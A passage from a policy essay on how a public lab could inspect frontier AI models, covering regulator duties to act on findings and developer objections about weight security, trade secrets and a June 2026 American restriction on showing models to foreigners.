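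Finally, the regulator must be required to respond to the lab's findings. The law could require a written decision, with reasons, to let the model go ahead, order changes or stop it, and could keep the model on hold if the regulator missed its deadline. The developer could appeal. This duty would allow the lab's findings to lead to binding decisions, but only where the regulator already has the power to make them. In the EU, the AI Act already lets the Commission evaluate models and appoint outside experts to help, who could presumably come from a public lab.

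Even under a well-written access duty, the public lab's inspectors would see each new model some weeks after its developers did, and would have a month to learn what the developers had learned over a year. Regular access would still narrow the gap in knowledge, since a lab that had examined every leading model for three years would know much better where to look in the next one.

### What developers could object to

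The most serious objection is about security, because every additional person who can reach a model's weights is another person a spy could bribe or deceive. Chatham House adds that designing good tests may require copying the model, and a copy could spread before anyone has finished testing the original.

Inspectors can avoid most of this risk by working on the company's premises, so that the weights never leave the building. But the company may then be able to watch the tests, since they run on its machines. A reasonable compromise would be a sealed computer in the company's data centre that the company can't monitor and the inspectors can't remove the weights from. It would be expensive and would require trusting whoever built it. Some risk would remain, so inspectors should ask for the weights only when a shallower inspection can't answer the question.

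Trade secrets are easier to protect. The public lab can test whether a model can design a virus without knowing how the company trained it, so letting the lab query the model and use a version without safeguards reveals little that a competitor could copy. Internal records reveal more, but drug regulators routinely see how companies make their medicines, and those companies still invent new ones. The objection about trade secrets is much stronger when the inspector works for a rival. If the public lab also sells models or shares them with industrial partners, a developer could fairly ask for a separate institute to do the inspecting.

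American developers could also object that they can't obey a European duty if their own government forbids them to show a model to foreigners. The restriction of June 2026 gives this objection a real basis. Europe could still refuse to let them sell the model there before an inspection, though that would give it no power over models they never sell there. It could also accept the American centre's test results in place of its own, but the centre would first have to resume publishing them, or at least show them to European regulators.
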